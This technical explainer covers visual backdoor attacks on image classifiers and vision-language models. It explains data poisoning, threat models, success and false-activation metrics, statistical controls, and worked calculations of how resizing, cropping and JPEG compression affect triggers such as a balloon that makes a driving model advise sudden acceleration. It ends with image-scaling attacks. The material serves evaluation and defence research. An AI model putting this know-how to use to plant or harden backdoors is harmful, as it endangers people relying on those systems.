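# Robustness of Visual Backdoor Triggers to Image Processing and Physical Conditions

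## What a visual backdoor is and how an image reaches the model

A visual backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input image contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a small pattern of pixels, an everyday object, or a property of the whole image, such as a faint overlay. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to give ordinary driving advice until a red balloon comes into view, and then to recommend sudden acceleration. The tampered model scores almost the same as a clean one on standard question-answering tests, so routine accuracy testing does not reveal the backdoor.

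The image of the balloon passes through a lens, a sensor, a good deal of software and usually file compression before it reaches the model. Each step changes pixel values, so a trigger that the model learned in one form may arrive in another.

### How training links the trigger to the output

Most attackers create a backdoor by data poisoning, in which they add poisoned examples to the training set that pair an image containing the trigger with the output they want. The share of such examples in the training set is the poisoning rate. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces data poisoning for backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class.

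Ordinary training teaches the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's output. The model adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors, and the trigger is the one feature that reliably predicts that output across otherwise unrelated images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs there naturally. Its example is the tennis ball, which works as a trigger on models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that nobody had tampered with.

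Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training minimises as a clean loss plus an attack loss. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and answer in text), puts a weight λ on the second part. In words, training looks for the parameters that minimise the model's error on the clean examples plus λ times its error on the poisoned ones:

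$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y'_j\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the model and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The *n* clean inputs *x* have correct outputs *y*, and the *m* poisoned inputs *x′* have the attacker's outputs *y′*, so the poisoning rate is *m*/(*n*+*m*). For a VLM, the input includes the user's text, and ℓ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. With λ = 1, the formula is ordinary training on the mixed dataset. An attacker who only supplies data is limited to λ = 1, but one who runs the training can change λ or use different losses for the clean and poisoned examples.

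The clean examples make the behaviour conditional. When Ni and colleagues used a football as the trigger and left out the clean examples, the model gave the attacker's answer on every test image, whether or not it contained a football.

A backdoor attack needs enough poisoned examples to have any effect. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger was meant to make LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM, refuse to answer. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that produce the attacker's output, was 0% at a poisoning rate of about 1% and 99.3% at 5%. A pattern blended over the whole image reached 97.3% at the lower rate. A trigger that fails after compression may therefore be one the model never learned properly, and only a test on unprocessed images can rule that out.

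### Digital triggers, physical triggers and adversarial examples

An attacker adds a digital trigger to an image file by changing its pixel values, so using the trigger requires control of the file at test time. Wenger and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption because it means access to the image-processing pipeline while the system is running. *CIS-BA* (2025), a study of attacks on object detectors, likewise holds that the need for image editing weakens such attacks in the real world. The objection is sound for a car or a door camera, where the image goes from sensor to model without an outsider handling it. It is much weaker for a chat assistant that accepts uploads, because the outsider supplies the file and the only remaining obstacle is whatever processing the service applies.

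A physical trigger is part of the scene that the camera records. The attacker needs to control only the scene, which may just mean wearing a pair of sunglasses. But the attacker does not control the pixels, because distance, angle, lighting and the camera determine how the trigger looks in the image file.

Some test images fall between the two. A digital pattern becomes part of the scene once somebody prints it and photographs the print. A synthetic trigger image shows a physical object that editing software or a generative model has inserted. Ni and colleagues used this kind of editing to make both their poisoned examples and the images for their largest test, and then tested on real photographs. A success rate on synthetic trigger images is evidence about the real object only so far as the edited object resembles the photographed one.

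Adversarial examples require no tampering with training. The attacker searches for a change to the input that makes a finished model err, exploiting what the model has already learned. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a trigger and then trains the model to respond to it. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. Both backdoor attacks and adversarial examples can use physical objects. Wenger and colleagues used off-the-shelf sunglasses as a backdoor trigger, whereas earlier researchers had fooled clean face-recognition models with specially designed eyeglass frames.

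Researchers do not always distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, counts AnyDoor among inference-time backdoor attacks. AnyDoor perturbs the test image and needs no access to training, so it is an adversarial attack under the definitions above. Some attacks do combine the two. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger optimised to disrupt how CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, pairs pictures with captions. Such a trigger might also disturb a clean VLM, so a tester should run the triggered images through an untampered copy of the model before attributing the result to the backdoor.

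### From the scene to the answer

For a VLM looking at the world through a camera, the path usually runs as follows.

1. Lens and sensor. The lens projects the scene onto a grid of light-sensitive elements, roughly one per pixel. Each element normally sits behind a single red, green or blue filter and so records one colour value out of three. Random noise enters here, and less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the centre.
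2. Camera processing. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, corrects defective pixels and uneven brightness, then estimates the two missing colour values at each pixel from its neighbours (demosaicing). It adjusts the colours for the lighting (white balance), and usually also reduces noise, compresses the range of brightness and sharpens edges.
3. Compression. The camera encodes the picture, typically as a JPEG or HEIF file, and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness.
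4. Resizing. Software scales the picture to the dimensions that the model accepts.
5. Cropping or padding. If the picture has the wrong shape, software cuts off its edges or adds blank borders. Some systems do this before resizing.
6. Vision encoder. This part of the model turns the pixels into numerical features. Many encoders divide the image into square patches and compute a feature vector for each.
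7. Visual tokens. A connector converts the features into vectors of the kind that the language model takes as input.
8. Language model. It processes the visual tokens together with the user's text and generates the answer piece by piece.

An image classifier processes an image in the same steps as a VLM through encoding, but then scores a fixed list of labels instead of writing text.

The first two stages come from Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, and the compression step from *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025). The list simplifies what real cameras do. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) notes that a modern image signal processor can have hundreds of proprietary stages. Two manufacturers may tune the same chip differently, according to Delbracio and colleagues, and phones often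 merge a burst of several frames into one photograph. A trigger that survives one phone's camera may therefore not survive another's, even at the same distance and in the same light.

Resizing can discard much of the detail in an image. Wenger and colleagues took their photographs with a 12-megapixel phone camera and worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels. If they shrank the whole frame, each pixel in the smaller image replaced about 240 in the original.

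A physical trigger has to pass through all eight stages. A digital trigger added to a finished file skips the lens, the sensor and the camera's processing. It also skips compression unless the file is saved again, as may happen when it is uploaded to a website. A tester can also add the trigger after resizing and cropping, directly to the array of numbers the encoder receives. This is convenient in code, but the resulting success rate does not measure the effect of any of the first five stages.

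### Where in a VLM the backdoor can sit

The encoder, the connector and the language model have separate parameters, and developers often train only some of them. According to Ni and colleagues, developers usually train LLaVA-1.5's connector and language model while keeping the encoder fixed. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) implanted backdoors in BLIP-2, another open VLM, by training only the connector.

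It seems that almost any part will do. *BackdoorVLM* compared several choices for LLaVA-1.5, using a patch trigger at a 5% poisoning rate:

| Parts trained | Success rate, refusal to answer | Success rate, swapping one concept for another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% |
| Connector and language model | 99.3% | 64.8% |
| All three | 99.9% | 77.1% |

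It is easy to train a model to refuse outright when the trigger appears, whichever part of the model is trained. Training it to change one concept in an otherwise normal answer is harder, and hardest when only the encoder is trained.

The choice probably also affects which triggers survive processing, though these figures do not measure that. With a fixed encoder, the connector and the language model can respond only to differences that the encoder already passes on, so they have little to respond to if a blurred or shrunken trigger barely changes the encoder's features. An attacker who trains the encoder can make it more sensitive to blurred or shrunken triggers.

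### Supplying the data or supplying the model

In most published attacks, researchers assume one of two kinds of attacker. The first supplies poisoned data. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a dataset in a public repository, knows nothing about the architecture or training procedure of the model trained on it, and cannot influence that training. Wenger and colleagues make much the same assumption. Such an attack is plausible because developers collect training data from many places. NIST notes that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy listed domains and replace their content.

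This attacker may also have to get past people who inspect the data and would notice if an image of a street had a caption about something else. Guo and colleagues therefore use a clean-label attack, which alters the images and leaves the text correct, and report success rates above 80%. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that change the labels.

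The second attacker supplies a finished model. Ni and colleagues assume a third-party developer with full access to the VLM's architecture and parameters, and Lyu gives the attacker all the training data and the whole training process. Such an attacker can choose the poisoning rate. Ni and colleagues used 3,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, a rate of 50%, matched each poisoned image with its unedited original, and chose how to weight the two losses. An attacker who supplies only data could rarely count on these conditions. *BackdoorVLM* lists the attack by Ni and colleagues as needing control of only the data, which contradicts Ni and colleagues' own description, so it is worth checking the threat model in the original paper before comparing two success rates.

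The two threat models differ not only in the poisoning rate but also in the attacker's control over how training images are varied, which can affect trigger survival. Developers commonly vary their training images at random, including the poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues trained with mirror images, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of the image's width or height. Such variation may teach the model to recognise a tilted or off-centre trigger, but a data supplier cannot know whether the developer will use it. A supplier of a finished model can choose variations to match the camera and resizing that the buyer is likely to use. High trigger survival when the attacker supplies the model is therefore weak evidence about survival when the attacker supplies only data.

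A test on the model as delivered can overstate how well a trigger will work in the deployed system, because the buyer may train the model further. Ni and colleagues took a model backdoored with a football trigger and trained it on 3,000 clean driving images, which reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. They doubt that a company that buys its VLM would do this, because it takes about as much work as fine-tuning a clean model. NIST, however, cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted through the buyer's fine-tuning.

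## Deciding what to measure

Researchers compare a few percentages to judge whether a trigger still works after an image is resized or captured by a camera, but they do not all calculate these percentages in the same way. Just the choice of which images to count can make a trigger that no longer works appear partly effective.

### Success, false activation and transformation robustness

On a classifier, the attack success rate (ASR) should leave out images that already belong to the target class, because the model would probably put them there anyway. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the exclusion into the definition:

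$$\mathrm{ASR}(S)=\Pr\big[\,C(S(x))=y_{\text{target}}\;\big|\;y\neq y_{\text{target}}\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a test image with true label *y*, *S* is the stamping process that adds the trigger, and *C* is the backdoored classifier. Abbasi and colleagues instead define the rate over all test images, including those already in the target class. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, a trigger that does nothing would score about 10%, and one that works half the time would score about 55%. With a thousand classes, the two definitions give nearly the same rate.

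A VLM that answers in text has no target class, but the attacker's output may still be the right answer for some images. For example, sudden braking is good advice when a child has just run into the road. A tester should exclude such scenes before counting successful attacks.

The false activation rate is the share of test images without the trigger that produce the attacker's output, with the same exclusion. Ni and colleagues call it the false attack rate, and *ReShift* (2026), a study of backdoors in VLMs that reason step by step, calls it ASR-C. The success rate means little without the false activation rate. The football model trained without clean examples scored 100% on both, so it was broken and produced the attacker's output whether or not the trigger was present.

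Less extreme cases are easier to misread. *BackdoorVLM* tested a patch meant to make LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful requests. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the model complied 32.3% of the time with the patch and 26.1% without it. Before any poisoning, it had complied 35.6% of the time. The patch added about six points, but someone who saw only the 32.3% might conclude that the backdoor worked on a third of images.

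For processed images, Li and colleagues define transformation robustness as the attack success rate after a transformation *T*:

$$R_T(S)=\mathrm{ASR}(T(S))=\Pr\big[\,C(T(S(x)))=y_{\text{target}}\;\big|\;y\neq y_{\text{target}}\,\big]$$

In *C*(*T*(*S*(*x*))), *S* stamps the trigger on the image *x*, *T* transforms the result, and *C* classifies it. Stamping the trigger after the transformation would give *C*(*S*(*T*(*x*))) instead. *T* can be a chain of steps, such as a resize, a crop and a JPEG save. If a step has a random setting, such as the position of the crop, *R* is an average over those settings, so the trigger may always fail at one crop position without this being visible in *R*.

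*R* depends on the model as well as the trigger. Li and colleagues raised it from under 2% to 100% for one small patch under one transformation by varying the poisoned training images. *R* is also hard to interpret without the success rate on untransformed images. An *R* of 55% means the trigger survived almost completely if its success rate started at 60%, but lost nearly half its effect if it started at 100%.

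The parts of the formula are harder to separate for a physical trigger, because the camera never records an untransformed version of the scene. The tester can only measure the success rate under stated conditions of distance, angle and light, and compare the results.

### Controls

A high success rate on triggered images does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor, because the trigger or the transformation might produce the same output even from a model without one.

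To rule out the first possibility, the tester shows the triggered images to a clean copy of the model. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, trained VLMs to ignore the main image and describe a small picture pasted into its corner. With plain pasted pictures, their backdoored LLaVA-1.6 succeeded on 92% of images from one test set, but a clean model also scored 43%, presumably because a competent model often mentions an inset photograph. When Lin and colleagues replaced the picture with faint noise or a meaningless patch, the clean model scored 2% or less. The backdoored model's 86% with the stronger noise trigger is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than its 92% with pasted pictures.

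This control is at least as important for physical triggers, because even an untampered driving model may correctly brake for a traffic cone in the road.

A trigger can also make a robot or other controller fail at its task without steering it towards the attacker's goal. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that a controller uses to predict the results of its actions. The repairs they tried reduced how strongly the trigger steered the controller towards the attacker's chosen action, but the trigger still made the controller fail. The tester should therefore count movements towards the attacker's target separately from ordinary failures. Because a bright patch might disturb an untampered controller too, the tester should make both counts on the clean model as well as the backdoored one.

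To check whether the transformation itself causes the target output, the tester applies it to trigger-free images and measures how often the backdoored model produces that output. This is the false activation rate under *T*. If heavy compression alone produces the target output for 30% of images, a transformation robustness of 35% is little evidence that the trigger survived.

The tester should also measure ordinary accuracy under the same transformation. Li and colleagues added noise that cut one classifier's accuracy to 36.4%, while the patch trigger still succeeded on every image. Few people would deploy a system that works so badly, so the trigger's survival under that much noise matters little in practice. A transformation that disables the trigger is also a poor defence if it ruins the model's ordinary accuracy. Accuracy can't replace the trigger-free control, because it doesn't distinguish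 misclassifications into the target class from other errors.

### How padding can become a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a patch to keep working after a service shrinks each image and fills the gap with a black border. The attacker could randomly shrink and pad the poisoned examples during training. If the clean examples are not padded too, every black border in the training set appears with the attacker's output. The border then predicts that output as reliably as the patch does, and the model may learn to respond to either.

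A test of whether the patch survives padding would then be unreliable, because the border may have produced the attacker's output. Li and colleagues recognised this problem in their own experiments. Before measuring success under such transformations, they applied the random flips and padding to the clean training images as well, so that a border no longer predicted the target label. A tester who did not train the model can't do this, but can show it padded images with no patch. A jump in the false activation rate would mean that the border is acting as a trigger.

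The same reasoning applies to any processing that only the poisoned examples went through, such as an extra JPEG save. Ni and colleagues, for example, created synthetic trigger images by editing only the poisoned examples, so traces of the editing also predicted the attacker's output. Their successes on real photographs suggest that the model did learn the objects. For the tests that used only synthetic images, a useful control would be pictures with a harmless object inserted by the same editor.

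### Scoring answers in free text

A classifier picks from a list of labels, so the tester only has to compare its output with the attacker's target label. A VLM can word the attacker's answer in many ways, so the tester needs a rule for which responses count as a successful attack.

Text matching is the simplest rule, and it works when the attacker wants fixed wording. *BackdoorVLM* counts a refusal only if it matches the planted sentence exactly, and an inserted message only if the answer ends with it. For a backdoor that swaps cars for bananas, the answer must name a banana where it should name a car. Exact matching misses paraphrases, while a keyword search wrongly counts answers such as "there is no banana".

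When the target output has no fixed wording, some researchers measure similarity of meaning. Lin and colleagues used a separate language model to turn the VLM's caption and the attacker's caption into vectors, and counted a success when their cosine similarity was at least 0.6. They chose the threshold that best separated the backdoored model's captions from a clean model's. Even when the input was only the small picture, just 90% of LLaVA-1.6's captions passed, so a success rate near 90% may be the highest such a test can give. Lin and colleagues also defined a success rate judged by people, because two captions can have similar vectors but different meanings, or the reverse.

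A language model can also grade the answers. *MTAttack* (2025), a study of backdoors with several targets, had GPT-4o score ordinary answers out of 100, and *ReShift* used a language model to rate how coherent the backdoored model's reasoning was. Both used the grader to judge quality. A tester who uses one to decide whether an attack succeeded should check a sample of its verdicts against human judgments.

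Whatever the method, evaluators have to decide how to score borderline answers before the test begins. If the attacker wants sudden acceleration, for example, they must decide whether advice to speed up gently counts. They must also apply the same rule to the clean model and the trigger-free images as to the triggered ones.

### How much a small test can establish

Ni and colleagues used 25 photographs for some of their physical triggers and 100 for the balloon. A success rate of 92% means 23 successes in the smaller set and 92 in the larger, and these are not equally strong evidence. A 95% confidence interval makes the difference visible. Its method of calculation captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

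$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of independent tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p̂* = 0.92 and *n* = 25, the midpoint is 0.864 and the half-width is 0.114, so the interval runs from about 75% to 98%, and the trigger could still fail one time in four. With the same *p̂* and *n* = 100, the interval is 0.904 ± 0.054, or about 85% to 96%.

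The midpoint of the Wilson interval is below 92% because the formula pulls it towards one half. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the effect as adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes. The textbook interval lacks this correction and gives 81% to 103% for 23 successes in 25 attacks. If all 25 attacks succeeded, the textbook interval would shrink to a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 87% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 test questions that the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

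False activation rates need intervals too, especially when the observed rate is zero. If none of 25 trigger-free images causes a false activation, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. With none in 1,000 images, the upper limit falls to about 0.4%.

Anglin also gives sample sizes for planning, using an interval closely related to the Wilson interval. If the true rate is around 90%, about 40 independent cases are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and about 145 are enough to estimate it to within 5. These calculations don't account for bias in the choice of photographs, so a hundred pictures from one sunny park are poor evidence about results in rain, even if the interval is narrow.

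### Why frames from one video are not separate tests

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures of the same balloon in the same light against the same background. If the model responds to the balloon in one frame, it will probably respond in the next, so the frames are not 300 independent tests.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of observations by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), to get the effective sample size. Here *B* is the number of observations in each group, and ρ measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Anglin applies this method to texts by the same person, and it also works for frames from the same scene.

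If an attack succeeds on 92% of the 300 frames in ten 30-frame clips, the Wilson interval is about 88% to 95% when the frames are treated as independent. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is about 19, which widens the interval to about 72% to 98%. Anglin recommends a further correction when there are few groups, which for ten clips lowers the bottom of the interval to about 68%. Filming more scenes would narrow the interval, but filming longer clips would barely change it.

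The value of ρ is seldom known in advance, so testers can instead use the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the data and recalculates the result each time. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared this method with Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent, although repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. The bootstrap intervals for individual models were a median of 4.1 times wider. Repeated answers from a VLM to one photograph also can't be treated as independent.

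Counting by scene is simplest. The tester decides beforehand what makes a scene a success, such as the model producing the attacker's output in at least half the frames, and then reports how many of the scenes were successes. Each new scene should have a new location or a new arrangement of the trigger, preferably both. Frame-by-frame results are still useful for showing the distance at which a trigger starts to work. Frames from one drive should never appear in both the training set and the test set, because the model would then be tested on near-copies of its training images.

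### What a report should state

Trigger size needs care because the size in the original photograph can be misleading. A sticker 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is less than six pixels wide after software shrinks the photograph to a width of 224 pixels. When Lin and colleagues used pasted pictures 32 pixels wide instead of 64, the success rate on one test set fell from 92% to 72%, although the smaller pictures also came from a different collection.

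| Item | Details to give |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger size | Width and height in pixels at the model's input, after all resizing; for a physical trigger, also its real size and distance |
| Transformation settings | Every step in order, with output size, resizing method, crop, padding and compression quality; whether the trigger went on before or after each step |
| Image source | Digital trigger, synthetic trigger image, photographed print or real object; camera model; any overlap with training scenes |
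| Counts | Successes and total, number of separate scenes, images excluded, 95% interval, and the scoring rule for free text |
| Controls | Success rate without the transformation; clean model on triggered images; backdoored model on transformed images without the trigger; ordinary accuracy under the same transformation |

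## Working out what resizing, cropping and compression do to a trigger

Resizing, cropping and JPEG compression follow fixed rules, so a tester can calculate the size, position and contrast a trigger will have when it reaches the encoder before running any model. The tester can't calculate the attack success rate this way, because it also depends on what the model learned. But if a crop removes 96% of a patch, that is a likely explanation for a failed attack.

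### Resizing and the choice of pixels

Software shrinks an image by computing each new pixel from one or more old ones. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies the old pixel closest to a sampling point. Basic bilinear resampling takes a weighted average of at most four old pixels around that point. Area resampling averages all the old pixels that the new one covers, with equal weight.

Suppose a block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks to a single pixel. Fifteen of the 16 pixels have a brightness of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the other is a trigger with a brightness of 210. Area resampling gives (15 × 50 + 210)/16 = 60, wherever the trigger is in the block. Nearest-neighbour resampling gives 210 if the trigger is at the sampling point and 50 otherwise. Bilinear resampling, with its sampling point at the centre of the block, averages the middle four pixels, which gives 90 if the trigger is among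 them and 50 otherwise. Area resampling therefore always leaves a faint trace of this trigger, while the other methods leave a stronger trace or none.

The ignored pixels soon add up. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gives the example of a 4-by-4 image that nearest-neighbour resampling shrinks to 2 by 2, where three quarters of the pixels have no effect on the result. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived a general limit on the share of pixels, *r*, that a method uses:

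$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

β is the scaling ratio (the old size divided by the new), and σ is the kernel width, the number of consecutive old pixels that can contribute to one new pixel. The subscripts stand for horizontal and vertical. If a road image 1,600 pixels wide shrinks to 336 with its proportions unchanged, β is 4.76 in both directions. The table applies the limit to the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three widely used software libraries. It includes bicubic resampling, which fits a smooth curve through a neighbourhood of 4 by 4 pixels.

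| Method | Largest share of pixels used, OpenCV and TensorFlow | Largest share of pixels used, Pillow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Bilinear | 17.6% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 70.6% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% |

Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels as the scaling ratio grows, while the other two libraries kept them fixed in the versions tested. The word "bilinear" in a test report is therefore ambiguous unless the report also names the library and version. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) notes that libraries still differ in how they smooth an image and where they place the sampling points.

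### A balloon at 10 and 20 metres

For a physical trigger, the calculation starts with the camera. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* covers about *fW*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. Resizing then multiplies this by a scale factor *s*:

$$w_{\text{input}} = s\,\frac{fW}{Z}$$

The front camera in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, has a focal length of about 1,270 pixels and takes images of 1,600 by 900 pixels. A balloon 0.3 metres wide is therefore about 38 pixels wide at 10 metres and 19 pixels wide at 20 metres.

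The value of *s* depends on how the software turns a wide picture into a square one. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The model's original code pads the picture to a square before shrinking it, so *s* is 336/1,600 = 0.21. The standard preprocessing for CLIP shrinks the shorter side to 336 pixels and then crops the centre, so *s* is 336/900 = 0.373.

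| Resizing rule | Distance | Balloon width at the input | Balloon area as a share of one patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pad, then shrink | 10 m | 8.0 pixels | 26% |
| Pad, then shrink | 20 m | 4.0 pixels | 6% |
| Shrink, then crop | 10 m | 14.2 pixels | 81% |
| Shrink, then crop | 20 m | 7.1 pixels | 20% |

The choice of rule matters almost as much as halving the distance. With padding, the balloon at 10 metres fills at most about a quarter of one of the 576 patches. If it lies where four patches meet, it fills only about 6% of each, so a small turn of the car can change how the balloon is split among the encoder's patches.

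The crop makes the balloon larger but can also remove it. It keeps only the central 900 of the 1,600 columns, which cover about 3.5 metres on either side of the camera's axis at a distance of 10 metres. As the car approached, a balloon tied to a post 4 metres to the side would be in the picture at 20 metres but drop out of it at about 11.

A plain red balloon should keep its colour under any of the resampling methods. Even nearest-neighbour takes about 50 samples from the balloon, all red, when it is 10 metres away and the image is padded. Lettering on the balloon with strokes two pixels wide in the photograph would be much less reliable.

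These figures don't account for blur or lens distortion, and they are calculated as if the balloon were a flat disc. They also don't apply to VLMs that cut a large photograph into tiles and encode each tile separately, because the balloon then reaches the encoder at a larger size. A tester should read the actual system's preparation code and change *f* and *s* to match.

### Cropping

Software for image classifiers often shrinks a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. A 20-by-20 patch in the corner of the 256-pixel image loses 16 of its rows and 16 of its columns, leaving a 4-by-4 fragment, or 16 of its 400 pixels. The same patch placed 16 pixels further in from both edges would lose no pixels.

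A random 224-pixel crop of a 256-pixel image has 33 possible positions in each direction, or 1,089 in all. The corner patch survives whole in only one of these and disappears completely in 63%. Averaging results over random crops hides these differences, so it is useful to record how much of the patch remains in each test image.

The central crop moves even an intact patch 16 pixels closer to the top and left edges of the picture. If the model learned the trigger at only one position, it may then fail to respond. A tester can separate the effect of this shift from that of lost pixels by moving the patch by the same amount in an uncropped image.

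### JPEG compression

A JPEG encoder first converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and it usually halves the resolution of the colour channels. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to the finest possible checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is a coefficient, which the encoder computes with the discrete cosine transform:

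$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}p(x,y)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the pixel's value minus 128, and *u* and *v* set how fine the pattern is in each direction. *C* is 1/√2 at 0 and 1 otherwise.

Up to this point, only some colour detail has been lost. Most of the loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder later multiplies the rounded number by the same step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

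We can compare two triggers that each change every pixel by 4 brightness levels, on a flat grey image saved at quality 50. The first brightens the whole block by 4. This affects only the flat coefficient, *F*(0,0), which rises by ¼ × ½ × 64 × 4 = 32. The step for that coefficient is 16, so 32 is stored as 2 and decodes to 32, leaving the trigger unchanged.

The other trigger is a checkerboard that alternates between +4 and −4. Most of it falls into the finest coefficient, *F*(7,7), which comes to about 26. The step there is 99, and 26/99 rounds to zero. The checkerboard also contributes to 15 other coefficients, but none exceeds 10 and all round to zero, so compression removes the trigger completely.

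The pattern's strength after compression doesn't always increase with the quality setting. In libjpeg, a common JPEG library, the rounding step for the finest detail is 50 at quality 75. The checkerboard's value of 26 is just over half of that, so it rounds up to one step and decodes as 50, nearly twice its original strength. At quality 70 the step is 59 and the pattern disappears. Near such a threshold, changing the quality by a few points can reverse the result, and other programs may number their quality settings differently.

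In a real photograph, the encoder rounds the sum of picture and trigger, so the result depends on both. Ordinary scenes contain little of the finest pattern, so the checkerboard would still vanish from most blocks, though it might survive in some with strong texture. A faint uniform shift often survives better than the flat-grey example implies. Raising every pixel by 1 adds 8 to the flat coefficient, or half a step. In a varied photograph, this pushes about half the blocks up by a full step and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average brightness still rises by about 1.

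The calculation also leaves out colour. If a trigger alternates between red and green from one pixel to the next, halving the colour resolution may average most of it away before quantisation. A red balloon 38 pixels wide loses less, because it is still 19 pixels wide in the colour channels.

### What to expect from different triggers

The same reasoning gives rough expectations for the main kinds of trigger. A geometric warp trigger bends the image slightly, moving its content by a few pixels without adding a pattern.

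| Trigger | Resizing | Cropping | JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch | Shrinks with the image, sometimes to less than a pixel | Lost if it is near an edge | A plain patch survives; fine detail inside it fades |
| Faint overlay | Survives if smooth, fades if grainy | Remains in the part that is left | Survives if smooth; grain vanishes at low quality |
| High-frequency pattern | Averaged away, or turned into a different pattern | Remains in the part that is left | Usually vanishes at low quality |
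| Geometric warp | Movements shrink with the image | Remains in the part that is left | Mostly survives |
| Whole object | Survives if it is still several pixels wide | Depends on where it is in the frame | Survives |

Resizing affects the warp more than compression does. A 2-pixel shift in the 1,600-pixel road image becomes 0.4 pixels after the image is padded and shrunk to 336 pixels, and an encoder may not register a shift that small. If the attacker warps the image after resizing, the shift stays at 2 pixels.

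A damaged trigger may still work, as Li and colleagues' patch did, if the model was trained on damaged versions of it. The table is therefore most useful for deciding which transformations to test first.

The order of the steps also matters. If the ±4 checkerboard is shrunk by a factor of exactly four with nearest-neighbour resampling, the sampled pixels are four apart and all have the same sign, so the checkerboard becomes a uniform shift of 4. JPEG at quality 50 preserves this shift, but would have erased the checkerboard if applied before resizing. Area resampling would have averaged the pattern to zero.

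This is called aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern because the samples are too far apart. Avoiding it requires at least two samples for every repeat of the pattern. The road image has one sample every 4.76 pixels, so only patterns that repeat every 9.5 pixels or more meet this condition. Engineers usually average pixels before sampling to remove finer patterns.

### When shrinking reveals a trigger

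An attacker can exploit aliasing through an image-scaling attack, in which a large, innocent-looking picture becomes a different image when software shrinks it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) showed that these attacks also worked against image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the attackers did not know the services' exact scaling methods or sizes.

The attacker starts with an ordinary large image and a small target image. An optimiser searches for the smallest change to the large image that makes its shrunken copy match the target, within a set tolerance at every pixel. The size of the change is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attack succeeds only if the shrunken copy matches the target and a person looking at the large image notices nothing.

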